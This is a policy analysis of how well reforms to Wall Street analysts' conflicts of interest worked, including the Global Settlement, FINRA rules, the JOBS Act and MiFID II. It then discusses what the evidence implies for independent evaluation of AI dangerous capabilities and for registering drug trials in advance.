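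Two other studies that GAO reviewed tested whether analysts' ratings were consistent with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who expects high earnings from a cheap share should recommend it. Ran Barniv and his co-authors found that in the 1990s analysts, on average, gave better ratings to shares that looked expensive according to their own forecasts. This relationship weakened after October 2000, when the SEC barred companies from giving important news to selected analysts before the public, and reversed after the 2002 and 2003 reforms. Chih-Ying Chen and Peter Chen also found that ratings followed forecasts more closely after Rule 2711, but that analysts still rated companies somewhat more favourably when those companies were raising more outside money or when the analysts' own firms did more underwriting.

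### Less bias and less information

Kadan and his co-authors also found that ratings as a whole became less informative. Ratings can become less biased and less informative at the same time. If a thermometer always reads three degrees too high, anyone who knows about the error can work out the exact temperature, which they couldn't do with an unbiased thermometer that shows only "cold", "mild" or "hot".

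Many firms, including eight of the ten original Settlement banks, also replaced their five ratings with three at about the time the rules took effect. Large investors had already learned to treat each of the old ratings as about one step lower than stated, so they lost little information to the bias. The new scale removed a distinction they had used. With three ratings, analysts who like a share and analysts who love it both rate it "buy", and an analyst who becomes more enthusiastic about a "buy" can't raise the rating.

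The mix of ratings changed too. Researchers usually measure how informative a rating is by how far the share price moves when it appears. By this measure, Kadan and his co-authors found that buys became more informative and lower ratings less informative, and that ratings became less informative on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 75 of every 100 ratings are buys, each of which raises the price by 1%, and that the other 25 each lower it by 3%. The average movement is 1.5%. If analysts then issue 50 buys and 50 lower ratings, and each moves the price by 1.2% in the expected direction, the average falls to 1.2%. Buys move the price more than before because they are harder to get, and lower ratings move it less because they are more common.

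Other studies disagree about how much information investors lost. Madureira found that investors largely ignored the many downgrades that banks issued when they switched to new scales, which made sense if the banks were mostly relabelling old opinions. He also found that ratings were still informative once the new scales were in place. Of the four studies that GAO reviewed on this question, three found that ratings had become less informative or had not changed. The fourth, by Michael Cliff, found that prices reacted more strongly to both buys and sells after Rule 2711.

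Some analysts restored the lost distinction by labelling their favourite buys "top picks". According to *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?*, top picks attracted more attention and trading than ordinary buys and were better investments, but they were also more likely to be companies that used the analyst's bank. Institutions could tell the good top picks from the bad ones, but small investors could not. The conflict of interest may therefore have partly moved into top picks, which the disclosed percentages did not show separately.

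### Banks inside and outside the Settlement

Comparing the twelve Settlement banks with their competitors is the best available test of what the Settlement added, because both groups faced the same market and the same industry-wide rules. *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) makes this comparison for 1998 to 2009.

Corwin and his co-authors compared each rating with the median rating of all analysts who covered the same company, which largely removes the effect of the market's collapse. For example, suppose an affiliated analyst rates a company 4.5 out of 5 when the median is 4. If bad news lowers every rating by one point, the analyst's rating falls to 3.5 and the median to 3, but the analyst is still half a point more favourable than the median. They counted an analyst as affiliated if the analyst's employer had sold the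 company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. Most earlier studies had counted only share sales.

Before the Settlement, affiliated analysts were biased both at the twelve banks it covered and at other banks. In her summary of the study, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Larocque (2017) reports that the bias afterwards fell by as much as 81% at the Settlement banks. At the other banks the bias remained strong, and affiliated analysts still issued more positive ratings and fewer negative ones. The change from five ratings to three did not explain the difference between the two groups.

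The bias that remained at the Settlement banks came from analysts who had worked there before 2003. Those who joined later showed none, and by the end of the period the bias was gone. Larocque suggests that the banks had changed their culture, hiring or training. At the other banks, earlier and later hires were both biased throughout.

Yuyan Guan, Hai Lu and Franco Wong, in another study GAO reviewed, compared analysts at investment banks, brokers and research firms from 1998 to 2007. After the reforms, analysts at Settlement banks became less optimistic than the others, issuing fewer favourable ratings and more unfavourable ones for the same companies. But investment bank analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts, and the reforms did not generally make ratings more profitable to follow. Forecasts may have worsened because analysts who rarely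 speak to bankers lose useful knowledge as well as pressure, but the study does not establish this. Armen Hovakimian and Ekkachai Saenyasiri found that analysts' forecasts in general became less inflated after the Settlement. The two results are compatible because forecasts can become less biased and still have larger errors.

Comparing countries is another way to allow for the bubble. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias in Affiliated Analyst Recommendations?*, by Wu, Wilson and Wu, studied analysts whose employers advised on mergers, in the United States and in countries where the Settlement had no direct effect. Suppose affiliated analysts' extra optimism fell by 0.3 points in the United States and by 0.1 elsewhere. Then 0.1 of the American fall could be due to a worldwide change of mood, and the remaining 0.2 to the American reforms.

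Wu and his co-authors found a significantly larger fall in bias in the United States than in other countries when they measured it over the 180 days around a merger announcement, but the evidence for the 90 days before the announcement was mixed. Their comparison supports the view that American reforms reduced the bias, but it cannot separate the effect of the Settlement from that of the industry-wide rules, because other countries had neither.

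### Why the studies disagree

Kadan and his co-authors found that affiliation no longer predicted optimistic ratings, while Corwin and his co-authors found that it still did at banks outside the Settlement. One likely reason for the difference is that the first study's main result pools all brokers. SEC staff told GAO that the Settlement banks did the vast majority of American investment banking, so they probably employed most of the affiliated analysts. If 80% of affiliated ratings came from Settlement banks that had lost their bias, and the rest came from banks where affiliated analysts were still ten percentage points more likely than unaffiliated ones to say buy, the average difference would be only two points, which a study could easily miss.

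The studies also define affiliation differently and cover different years. Kadan and his co-authors' data end in 2004, and the earlier version of their paper covered only share sales. A bank that helps a company sell bonds or buy a competitor also wants to keep it as a client, and some of the remaining bias may have come from those relationships. Madureira's finding that firms outside the Settlement still said "hold" when they meant "sell" supports the findings of Corwin and his co-authors.

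Leslie Boni's result conflicts with the others more directly. Her study found that the Settlement banks had become more optimistic, while the other five studies in GAO's review that examined changes in optimism found ratings becoming less positive or more negative. But GAO notes that her study did not control for differences between analysts or other factors that might have influenced their ratings, so it deserves less weight than the comparisons within the same companies.

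### Whether disclosure or separation did the work

Rules 2711 and 472 introduced conflict disclosure and the separation of research from banking on the same day, after the bubble had burst and while prosecutors were publishing analysts' emails. No group of banks had to adopt only one of these remedies, so researchers could not compare their effects. GAO concluded that the evidence does not show that any specific reform caused the improvement.

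The comparison between banks still shows that disclosure and basic separation were not enough to remove the bias, even together. The bias remained at banks outside the Settlement, although they, like the other banks, had to disclose their conflicts, print the percentages of their buy, hold and sell ratings, and have analysts certify that their reports reflected their own views. They also had to follow the basic separation rules, under which bankers could not supervise analysts and analysts could not receive a bonus for a particular deal.

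The Settlement's stricter separation may explain the difference. It kept bankers out of decisions about research budgets, analysts' pay and which companies to cover, and it required a chaperone when bankers and analysts discussed deals. But the Settlement banks also had to make some extra disclosures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separation.

The banks in the Settlement also had more to fear. They paid more than $1.4 billion in penalties and other payments, and regulators published thousands of pages of the banks' internal documents. Each bank hired an outside monitor to check its compliance. Madureira notes that the formal record of each bank's misconduct could count against it in any future case. He also cites a 2004 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that overworked regulators were focusing mostly on the biggest firms. Corwin and his co-authors attribute the improvement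 mainly to this threat. They conclude that the Settlement raised the expected cost of biased research, and that the industry-wide rules were "largely ineffective" at large banks outside it.

The two groups also differed before the reforms, since regulators had not chosen the Settlement banks at random. Large, famous banks with damaged reputations might have improved more than others under any rules, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of the Settlement's terms. However, SEC staff told GAO that some firms outside the Settlement had voluntarily adopted its terms. If those firms became less biased as a result, the comparison understates the effect.

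Overall, the evidence favours strict separation backed by serious enforcement over disclosure with light separation. It does not show that strict separation would have worked without the enforcement, or that disclosure contributed nothing.

Bond analysts came closest to being subject to disclosure rules without separation rules. Regulation AC covered them, but Rules 2711 and 472 and the Settlement did not, even though bond analysts faced similar pressure. One analyst who covered Enron's bonds later testified that she had felt pressure from her superiors not to criticise the company publicly because it was an important client. In 2004 an industry association published voluntary principles for bond research and opposed binding rules. NASD and NYSE examiners then found many cases in which firms did not follow the principles. Of 55 examinations of bond research between 2005 and 2010, 11 found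 deficiencies, mostly in firms' procedures or disclosures. This is evidence against relying on a voluntary code, but GAO cites no study that measured bias in bond research, so we cannot tell from this case how well disclosure limits bias without separation.

### What inspectors could and could not see

GAO published its review in January 2012, after Congress asked how well the reforms were working. It concluded that the reforms had helped address analysts' conflicts of interest and were associated with better recommendations. Most of the brokers, investors and other observers it interviewed agreed.

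The regulators pointed to 791 examinations covering the research rules, which NASD, NYSE and their successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), carried out between 2005 and 2010. They found deficiencies in 309 (39%), but most were minor, and they referred only 38 for disciplinary action. They also found deficiencies in eight of 36 examinations of whether banks were complying with the Settlement. One of those banks disclosed that its system for blocking electronic messages between analysts and bankers had failed for nearly nine months.

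FINRA took only ten enforcement actions in six years against firms for mixing research with banking. The five against Settlement banks mostly concerned poor disclosure, while three of the five against other firms were for letting bankers influence analysts' pay. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the finding that the conflict remained stronger at firms outside the Settlement.

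A low number of violations is weak evidence that research is unbiased. Inspectors mainly check whether a firm has the right procedures and disclosures. A firm can pass while its analysts continue to please clients, and the statistical studies suggest this happened at banks outside the Settlement. Examinations covering the research rules also fell from 221 in 2005 to 65 in 2010.

Some people GAO interviewed warned that firms could get around certain restrictions. An investor group pointed out that analysts and bankers on different floors can still talk outside the office. Two of the monitors recognised this limit, but their reports suggest that physical separation reinforced the message that the two groups were not supposed to talk. The rule on pay has a larger gap. A bank may not reward an analyst for bringing in banking business, but it may base bonuses on the whole firm's profits. Banking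 can be a major source of those profits, so an analyst who offends a client can still expect a smaller bonus.

Several brokers told GAO that the conflict-of-interest disclosures had become so long and complicated that they were less useful to investors. Investor groups complained that the disclosures contained too little information to judge how serious a conflict was. Both complaints can be right, because a report can list every relationship between a bank and a company without indicating how much any of them influenced the rating.

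Some critics wanted regulators to remove the conflict by banning firms from combining research with banking. Regulators decided against it because research did not pay for itself. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, quoted the law professor John Coffee in 2003 calling the Settlement an "uneasy compromise". Coffee argued that there would be less research if banking did not subsidise it, and that every intelligent analyst knew where the money came from.

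GAO's one recommendation was that the SEC formally assess whether to extend the Settlement's remaining terms to all firms. FINRA was reluctant. Its officials argued that some terms were expensive, especially for small firms, and that imposing them on firms nobody had accused of misconduct would be unfair. Five years later, Corwin and his co-authors reported that it was at those firms that the bias had survived.

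## What happened when the rules were loosened and when research was paid for separately

In April 2012, three months after GAO published its review, Congress relaxed the rules for analysts covering small, newly listed companies. In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end what remained of the Global Settlement. Europe tried a different kind of separation in 2018 by making investors pay for research directly. Researchers could not tell which of the 2002 and 2003 rules had worked because so many arrived together. The later changes are useful as evidence partly because they were narrower.

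### Analysts return to the pitch meeting

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act was meant to make it easier for companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue to hold an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. Under the earlier rules, analysts could not join bankers in pitching to run an IPO or talk to potential investors before the sale. The Act let analysts attend pitch meetings, join the bank's investigation of the company, and speak to investors at the bankers' request. But banks still could not tie analysts' pay to banking revenue, analysts could not promise favourable coverage, and reports had to carry the same disclosures as before.

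More contact could have made research better or worse. An analyst who meets a company's managers early may understand the business better. *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field and colleagues, 2018) quotes a press report about Twitter's 2013 IPO. According to the report, analysts at the underwriting banks expected Twitter's 2015 revenue to be about 28% lower than four outside analysts had forecast in published research. The underwriters' analysts had apparently learned something from their access, but they published nothing and shared their more pessimistic view with the banks' clients in conversation.

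Dambra and colleagues tested the Act's effect using IPOs from January 2004 to June 2014. Their sample was 506 companies with forecasts from both affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, and 411 of these were small enough to fall under the Act's revenue limit. For each company, they measured how far each group's first quarterly earnings forecasts were from the actual result. They checked whether affiliated analysts' accuracy, relative to that of unaffiliated analysts, fell more for small companies than for large ones after the Act took effect. A change in the economy that made forecasting harder for every analyst would cancel out in this comparison.

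After the Act, the forecast errors of affiliated analysts covering small companies grew by 0.42% of the share price relative to the other groups, and nearly all of the added error was optimism. On a $20 share, 0.42% is about 8 cents in a forecast of quarterly earnings per share. Before the Act, each group's average error stayed between 0.2% and 0.8% of the share price every year. Afterwards, it was about 0.4% for the analysts the Act did not affect and 1.2% to 1.3% for those it did.

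The researchers used forecasts because ratings had little room to rise. In 2010, two years before the Act, when the 2002 and 2003 rules still applied in full, more than 80% of the analysts in the sample who were affiliated with underwriters gave newly listed companies a buy, the highest of three ratings.

Investors discounted the new research, but not by enough. Share prices moved less when affiliated analysts published their first reports, which suggests that some buyers had become warier. Even so, someone who bought shares in a small company about a week after the first such report and held them until just after the next earnings announcement did 3.68% worse than the market on average, compared with 0.32% worse before the Act. The losers were probably small investors, because earlier research had found that institutions tend to sell when analysts begin coverage and that small investors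 take analysts' advice literally.

The Act loosened the rules on contact between analysts and bankers but left those on pay and disclosure alone, so this is better evidence about a single rule than any study of the original reforms could provide. It suggests that the restrictions on contact had been limiting bias, and that bias can grow even when banks disclose their conflicts and are barred from paying analysts for deals. Analysts may have responded to pressure in joint meetings, or to a greater reward for optimism. Dambra and colleagues found that optimistic forecasts became more closely associated with higher offer prices and heavier trading, both of which earn banks money. They do not claim that the optimism caused either, because the pricing and much of the trading came before the analysts published.

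The study has limits. Its comparison group of larger companies is small, with only 37 going public in the later period. The Act also drew more biotechnology companies into the market, though the results were similar without them. It also let affiliated analysts publish sooner after an IPO, in practice after 25 days instead of 40, which might explain some of the drop in accuracy but not the optimism.

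Free Writings (2018), a blog on securities law, objects that it is hard to tell how much analysts' involvement in IPOs changed. The researchers knew the law had changed but could not observe the meetings. If many banks kept their analysts away, however, the average would understate the effect on those who took part. The Settlement's restrictions also still applied to the largest banks, which would make the measured effect smaller still.

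Dambra warned in an interview with the University at Buffalo (2018) that extending these provisions could produce more over-optimistic research and favour large institutions. By then FINRA had extended some of the looser rules to larger companies.

### One rulebook for every firm

FINRA replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241 in 2015. The new rule was looser in some respects and stricter in others. It bars bankers from reviewing draft research, even to check facts, which the old rule had allowed. It also makes firms limit bankers' influence over which companies analysts cover, a restriction that had previously applied only to the Settlement banks. A companion rule, Rule 2242, covers bond research, which the earlier rules had left out.

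Rule 2241 generally sets out what a firm must achieve and lets the firm decide how. Each firm must have barriers "reasonably designed" to insulate analysts from bankers, whereas the Settlement banned all direct communication between them except in listed circumstances, often with a lawyer or compliance officer listening. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the banks said this ban prevented harmless contact, such as a banker asking an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call or telling an analyst that an investor wanted an introduction.

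In June and December 2025 the banks asked to be released from the remaining terms, and on December 5 the SEC (2025) consented. The Settlement's terms were to lapse if regulators adopted rules that replaced them, and the SEC accepted that Rule 2241 had largely replaced them. A federal court later approved the change.

SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda, in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), called the settlement's terms "outdated and costly". He pointed out that they came from an enforcement action, so the public never had the chance to comment on them as it would on an ordinary rule. He also blamed them, along with other regulation, for a decline in research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies, and expected their removal to expand coverage. But the law firm Simpson Thacher, in *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research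 Analyst Settlement* (2025), thinks the practical effect may be limited because Rule 2241 contains many of the same obligations, though it also sees a chance of more research on smaller companies.

These two expectations are hard to reconcile. If Rule 2241 already does most of what the Settlement did, ending the Settlement cannot save banks much money, so there is little reason to expect a large increase in research. Large savings would mean that the Settlement restricted banks in ways that Rule 2241 does not.

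Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, attacked the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* column, *The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again* (2025). He was especially concerned about losing the chaperones. Soon after the Settlement was signed, he had said in FRONTLINE's *The Wall Street Fix* that it meant little without a complete separation of research from investment banking.

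Two SEC directors, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, replied that the Settlement had been a "stopgap" and that the current rules were "broader in scope" and "more enforceable in practice". Lofchie summarises their statement in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* and argues that regulators should go further. He would cut back or abolish the rules on how banks pay analysts and who decides which companies analysts cover, because he thinks these rules discourage research that is good for the market.

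In January 2026, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, published the most detailed answer to Levitt, *Time to Move On*. Rule 2241 applies to more than 250 firms that the Settlement never covered. Levitt had cited an analyst at one such firm who improperly solicited business from a company planning an IPO in 2014. Cook replied that FINRA had punished that firm under its own rules, and had also punished several Settlement banks whose analysts did the same thing in the same IPO despite the chaperones. He added that regulators had brought every later case about biased research under the general rules and none under the Settlement.

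Cook's example shows that the Settlement was not a complete safeguard. The lack of cases brought under it is harder to interpret, because banks may have obeyed its terms or regulators may have found their own rules easier to use. Neither Cook nor Uyeda cites a study of whether affiliated analysts became more or less biased under Rule 2241. Corwin and his co-authors provide the best evidence that industry-wide rules were too weak, but it ends in 2009 and concerns the rules that Rule 2241 replaced, so it cannot settle the dispute.

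The end of the Settlement will allow a better test, in which researchers could compare the released banks with firms that had only ever followed Rule 2241 to see whether affiliated analysts at the released banks become more optimistic relative to their competitors. A year of ratings is probably too little, because the old bias took years to disappear from the Settlement banks and may return just as slowly.

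The rules may change again before anyone can run that test. FINRA held a roundtable on research in January 2026, and its agenda for October lists a plan to "streamline" the research rules. It was still gathering views on the plan. FINRA says in the agenda that any change must be consistent with existing statutes. That should protect the provisions that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires, including barriers between analysts and bankers, but it leaves FINRA free to relax much of the detail.

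### Independent research at the banks' expense

The Settlement also made banks pay for research they did not control. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* counts this among the Settlement's main safeguards. The ten original banks agreed to spend $432.5 million over five years on reports from independent firms, and they had to offer these reports free to their customers alongside their own. Each bank had to use at least three independent firms. An outside consultant chose them, so the bank could not pick the most agreeable ones.

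The scheme was aimed at ordinary customers. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Enforcement Settlement with Wall Street Investment Firms* (2003) noted that large institutions tend to do their own analysis, while many small investors had relied on the banks' advice. A second opinion helps people who cannot tell how far to discount the first. But the banks only had to make the reports available, and there is little public evidence of how many customers read them or changed a decision because of them. The obligation expired in 2009, and regulators did not renew it.

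Evidence on the quality of independent research comes mostly from before the scheme began. *Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) covers ratings from February 1996 to June 2003. After adjusting for risk, the shares that independent firms rated as buys returned almost eight percentage points a year more than the investment banks' buys. But the banks' hold and sell ratings did better than the independents' by about 4.5 points a year.

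Both results make sense if banks had capable analysts who were reluctant to criticise clients. Their buy ratings included companies that deserved lower ones, but they rarely issued hold or sell ratings, so those were informative. Independent firms had less reason to flatter the companies they rated, but their analysis was not better in every respect. Paying for independent research could therefore correct a bank's excessive optimism, while the bank's own research remained useful.

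### Making investors pay

Even an analyst with no banking clients has a reason to encourage trading, because fund managers have traditionally paid for research through the commission on their trades. A manager might have paid a broker $100,000 in commission when executing the trades was worth only $40,000. The other $60,000 bought reports, calls with analysts and meetings with companies. The money came out of the fund, so the manager's clients paid for research without seeing what it cost, and the manager had little reason to check whether it was worth the price.

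The EU ended this arrangement in January 2018 with MiFID II, a law on financial markets that also applied in Britain. Fund managers had to pay for research from their own revenue or from a separate account funded by a charge their clients had agreed to. Most large managers chose to pay for it themselves and then bought less.

*Should Information Be Sold Separately?* (Guo and Mota, 2021) found that the rule reduced the number of analysts covering each company. The reduction was concentrated in large companies, which already had many analysts, rather than the small and medium-sized ones critics had worried about. Forecasts became more accurate. Less accurate analysts were more likely to drop out, and those who remained improved.

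*The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) also found fewer analysts, more accurate forecasts, and stronger share price reactions to the remaining analysts' recommendations. It found some evidence that shares became harder to trade. Investment firms did more research of their own, but this private research doesn't help small investors who used to read brokers' reports. The public may therefore have lost more information than these measures of analyst quality suggest.

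Governments nevertheless relaxed the rules, mainly out of concern for smaller companies and the competitiveness of their stock markets. In 2021 the EU exempted research on companies worth up to €1 billion from the rules. Britain let fund managers combine payments for research and trading again from August 2024, on conditions such as setting a budget. The EU adopted a similar change later that year and gave member states until June 2026 to put it into national law. Guo and Mota's findings give little support to the worry about small companies. But studies made soon after 2018 could not rule out damage that took longer to appear, and politicians may have given more weight to complaints from brokers and small companies than to forecast accuracy.

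MiFID II addressed a different conflict from the one between research and banking. A fund manager who pays for a report has good reason to want an accurate one, but the analyst's employer may still hope to underwrite the next share sale by the company the report covers. The European results therefore show what can happen when readers pay for research directly, but not the effect of removing bankers' influence over it.

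### What a lost analyst costs

If separation leaves the public with much less research, the damage could outweigh the benefit of reducing bias. That damage is difficult to measure because analysts tend to drop companies when they expect bad news. If a company's share price falls after an analyst drops it, the cause may be the bad news rather than the loss of research.

Kelly and Ljungqvist (2007), in *The Value of Research*, got around this by studying analysts who stopped coverage for reasons that had nothing to do with the company. They found 16,253 cases between 2000 and 2005 in which a broker dropped a company because the broker was closing its research department, abandoning a whole industry or cutting back for similar reasons. When FleetBoston closed its Robertson Stephens unit in July 2002, for example, nearly 600 companies lost an analyst.

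Kelly and Ljungqvist found some of these cases in the notices that brokers have had to publish since 2003 when they stop covering a company. In one notice, the broker explained that the decision was unrelated to any change in the companies' condition. In others, brokers mentioned a possible bankruptcy or weak interest from investors. Kelly and Ljungqvist estimated that only about one in seven dropped companies lost its analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects. An investor who saw an analyst leave without explanation would therefore usually have been right to worry, and a truthful notice could spare a company dropped for unrelated reasons from undeserved suspicion.

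Share prices fell by 0.47% on the day a broker announced one of these unrelated departures and by 0.64% within three trading days, and they did not recover. At the 838 companies that lost their last analyst, the fall was about 1.1%, or $8.4 million for the average company. The fall was smaller where more analysts remained, so losing one of fifteen matters much less than losing the only one. The average surprise in companies' later earnings also grew by 16.9% compared with similar companies that had kept their analysts.

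Investors who could not replace the research probably suffered most. Large institutions bought shares when coverage ended, which implies that individuals and smaller institutions sold. Hong and Kacperczyk, whom Kelly and Ljungqvist cite, found that when mergers between brokers reduced the number of analysts covering a company, the remaining forecasts became more optimistic, apparently because the analysts faced less competition. A separation rule that drove out enough analysts could therefore bring back some of the bias it was meant to remove.

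### Whether separation reduced coverage

Kelly and Ljungqvist blame both the rules and the market for the cuts. Research earns almost nothing directly, so banks paid for it with money from trading and investment banking. Trading revenue fell during the long decline in share prices after 2000. Kelly and Ljungqvist also say the Settlement stopped investment banking revenue from subsidising research. In fact, its terms kept bankers out of decisions about the research budget but did not require research to pay for itself.

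The timing of the cuts helps separate the two causes. The table counts only cases in which brokers dropped companies for their own reasons.

| Year | Companies dropped | Events that could have affected research |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,955 | Share prices peak and begin to fall |
| 2001 | 1,783 | US exchanges finish switching to prices in cents, which cuts dealers' margins |
| 2002 | 3,864 | Rule 2711 takes effect in July |
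| 2003 | 2,976 | Ten banks agree to the Global Settlement in April |
| 2004 | 2,736 | Two more banks accept similar terms |
| 2005 | 2,939 | No major new rule |

The cuts more than doubled in 2002, the year before the Settlement, and then eased. Rule 2711 may have contributed, and so may the expectation of a settlement, which regulators announced in principle that December. But some of the deepest cuts came at firms the Settlement never covered, including Robertson Stephens and Wells Fargo. These firms had reasons to abandon research that were unrelated to the Settlement's terms.

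Cuts were still about 50% above their 2000–2001 level in 2004 and 2005, when share prices had partly recovered. The rules may have had a lasting effect, but a lasting fall in what brokers earned from each trade could also explain this. Comparing cuts at Settlement banks with cuts at similar firms outside the Settlement would help to distinguish these explanations, but the yearly totals do not separate the two groups.

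The decline in research began before the Settlement and could have other causes, although Uyeda said it was "not a coincidence" that research had declined since 2004. Cook, who agreed with Uyeda about ending the terms, attributed the shrinking coverage to "a variety of factors". Newly listed companies were not short of research under the old restrictions. Dambra and colleagues excluded IPOs with missing data and those from the months when the Act's effect on analysts was unclear. Of the 1,062 that remained, at least 1,035 had an analyst's report within 180 days. The shortage mainly affects small companies that have been listed for longer, and letting analysts attend pitch meetings does little for them.

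The European experience is better evidence that rules can reduce coverage, because MiFID II changed who paid for research and the number of analysts fell soon afterwards. Stopping bankers from pressuring analysts may not have the same effect if the bank keeps funding the analysts' work. But a bank that can no longer use research to win clients has one less reason to fund it, and may fund less of it.

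## How far the analyst evidence applies to AI, and what each rule would reveal

On Wall Street, strictly separating analysts from investment bankers, backed by serious enforcement, reduced bias, while disclosure with lighter separation left much of it. AI regulators can't assume that the same rules would work equally well, because dangerous capability evaluations differ from stock ratings in who can check them, who reads them and who writes them.

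### Predictions that events rarely check

Investors can soon check an analyst's work against earnings and share prices. There is no similar way to check a developer's conclusion that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon. If nobody makes a weapon, the conclusion may have been right, or it may be that the safeguards held or nobody tried. Analysts slanted the parts of their research that were hardest to check, and most conclusions from dangerous capability evaluations are harder to check than a buy rating.

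A clean test result, meaning one with no harmful answers, may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strong that evidence is. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 and a safer model to 1 in 200. A clean run of 138 prompts is twice as likely from the safer model, so it is useful evidence. If the rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a run of 520 prompts, the size of a benchmark called AdvBench, will be clean 59% of the time for the worse model and 77% for the safer one, so a clean result barely distinguishes them. If the worse model's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the safer model's is half that, even 100,000 prompts would not make a clean run twice as likely from the safer model. Kaur argues that current evidence does not rule out harmful answers about weapons being that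 rare, but does not claim that they are.

A published track record would therefore help readers less in AI than in stock research, because they would have few outcomes to check it against. Separation could still reduce bias, but researchers would struggle to show that it had. Rules that reveal a tester's methods become more valuable, since readers have to judge the test instead of the outcome. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because attackers or government testers may soon show that a low rating was wrong. Developers could also make more predictions that outsiders can check, such as the three-to-six-month forecasts of a model's performance that McCaslin and colleagues ask for.

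### Few independent tests of the same model

Economists could measure the bias of affiliated analysts because other analysts covered the same companies, but outsiders seldom test a leading AI model without its developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluation reports between mid-April 2025 and September 2026, and METR produced five of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other report covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

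A second test also does not always provide a meaningful check on the first. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The paper sorts access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can send prompts and read answers but know almost nothing else, and at the highest they can examine the model's internal workings and receive comprehensive information. An evaluator at the lowest level who finds nothing alarming has added little to the developer's own report.

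Many AI models have no outside tester, which makes outside evaluators more valuable for AI than independent research was for stocks. When a company lost its only analyst, its share price fell more than when it lost one of several. A rule that relies on readers comparing rival reports would also help less with AI than with stocks, because readers often have no rival report to compare.

### Readers who cannot correct the price

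Large investors discounted conflicted ratings, and their trades helped keep share prices about right for everyone else. System cards have no such market. An expert who thinks a card understates the danger can publish a critique, but cannot profit by betting against the card or move a price that other readers rely on. An investor could also avoid a loss by ignoring a misleading buy rating, whereas someone who ignores a misleading system card can still be harmed by an attack that the model made possible.

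A conflict-of-interest statement would therefore help less with AI evaluations than it did with stock research. It would also tell readers almost nothing new, because they already know that OpenAI sells the models it tests. A small investor, by contrast, might not have known which bank had underwritten a company's shares.

AI regulators do have one advantage in that they can decide who gets the full results. Under the "trust but verify" approach that Singer and colleagues defend, expert officials could do some of what large investors did on Wall Street, provided they see more than the public does. Officials would also need the power to act on what they see, which large investors did not need because they could sell their shares.

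### Hazardous details and self-assessment

Some details of dangerous capability tests could help someone build a weapon, which isn't a concern when a bank publishes a stock analyst's full reasoning. A rule requiring full publication of AI tests will therefore always need exceptions, which developers can abuse. Totals, test names and dates are mostly safe to publish, so exceptions would weaken a rule that requires only those less. Outside evaluators can read the hazardous parts in private.

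Publishing even a list of tests carries some risk. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, warns that if a registry left out hazardous projects, a novice could use the gaps to identify those projects. This risk seems smaller for dangerous capability evaluations, because developers already publish the areas they test.

The most important difference for separation is that AI developers judge their own products, while analysts rated other companies' stocks. Internal separation is therefore less likely to work for AI than it was on Wall Street, which strengthens the case for using outside evaluators.

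Drug companies are in much the same position as AI developers. They pay for trials of their own drugs, know the results first and lose sales if the results are bad. For one rule, advance registration, their experience is better evidence than anything from Wall Street.

### What registration did for drug trials

In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register clinical trials in advance if they wanted to publish them, according to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016). Many still registered late or not at all. US law also requires sponsors of certain trials to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post summary results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated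 with California universities*.

Registration can expose researchers who change a study's main outcome after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of them registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered in advance, two (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, and without a registered main outcome, the researchers could have presented those 12 as successes.

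The difference is striking, but a before-and-after comparison can't by itself show what caused it. Drug companies may have had fewer effective heart drugs left to test after 2000, for instance. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. Researchers had not switched to tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

Companies can also withhold a whole trial. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared journal articles with files at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The FDA sees every mid- and late-stage trial of a drug that a company wants approved. For 12 older antidepressants, companies had accurately published 11% of the trials that the FDA did not consider positive. For four newer ones, approved between 2008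 and 2013, they had accurately published 7 of 15 such trials (47%) and all 15 positive trials. Selective reporting inflated the apparent effectiveness of the older drugs by 0.10 on a standard scale and that of the newer ones by 0.05.

That is a real improvement, but journals could still badly mislead readers about a single drug. The FDA had seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, two positive and five negative. Doctors who relied on journals saw the two positive ones. Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of the other five.

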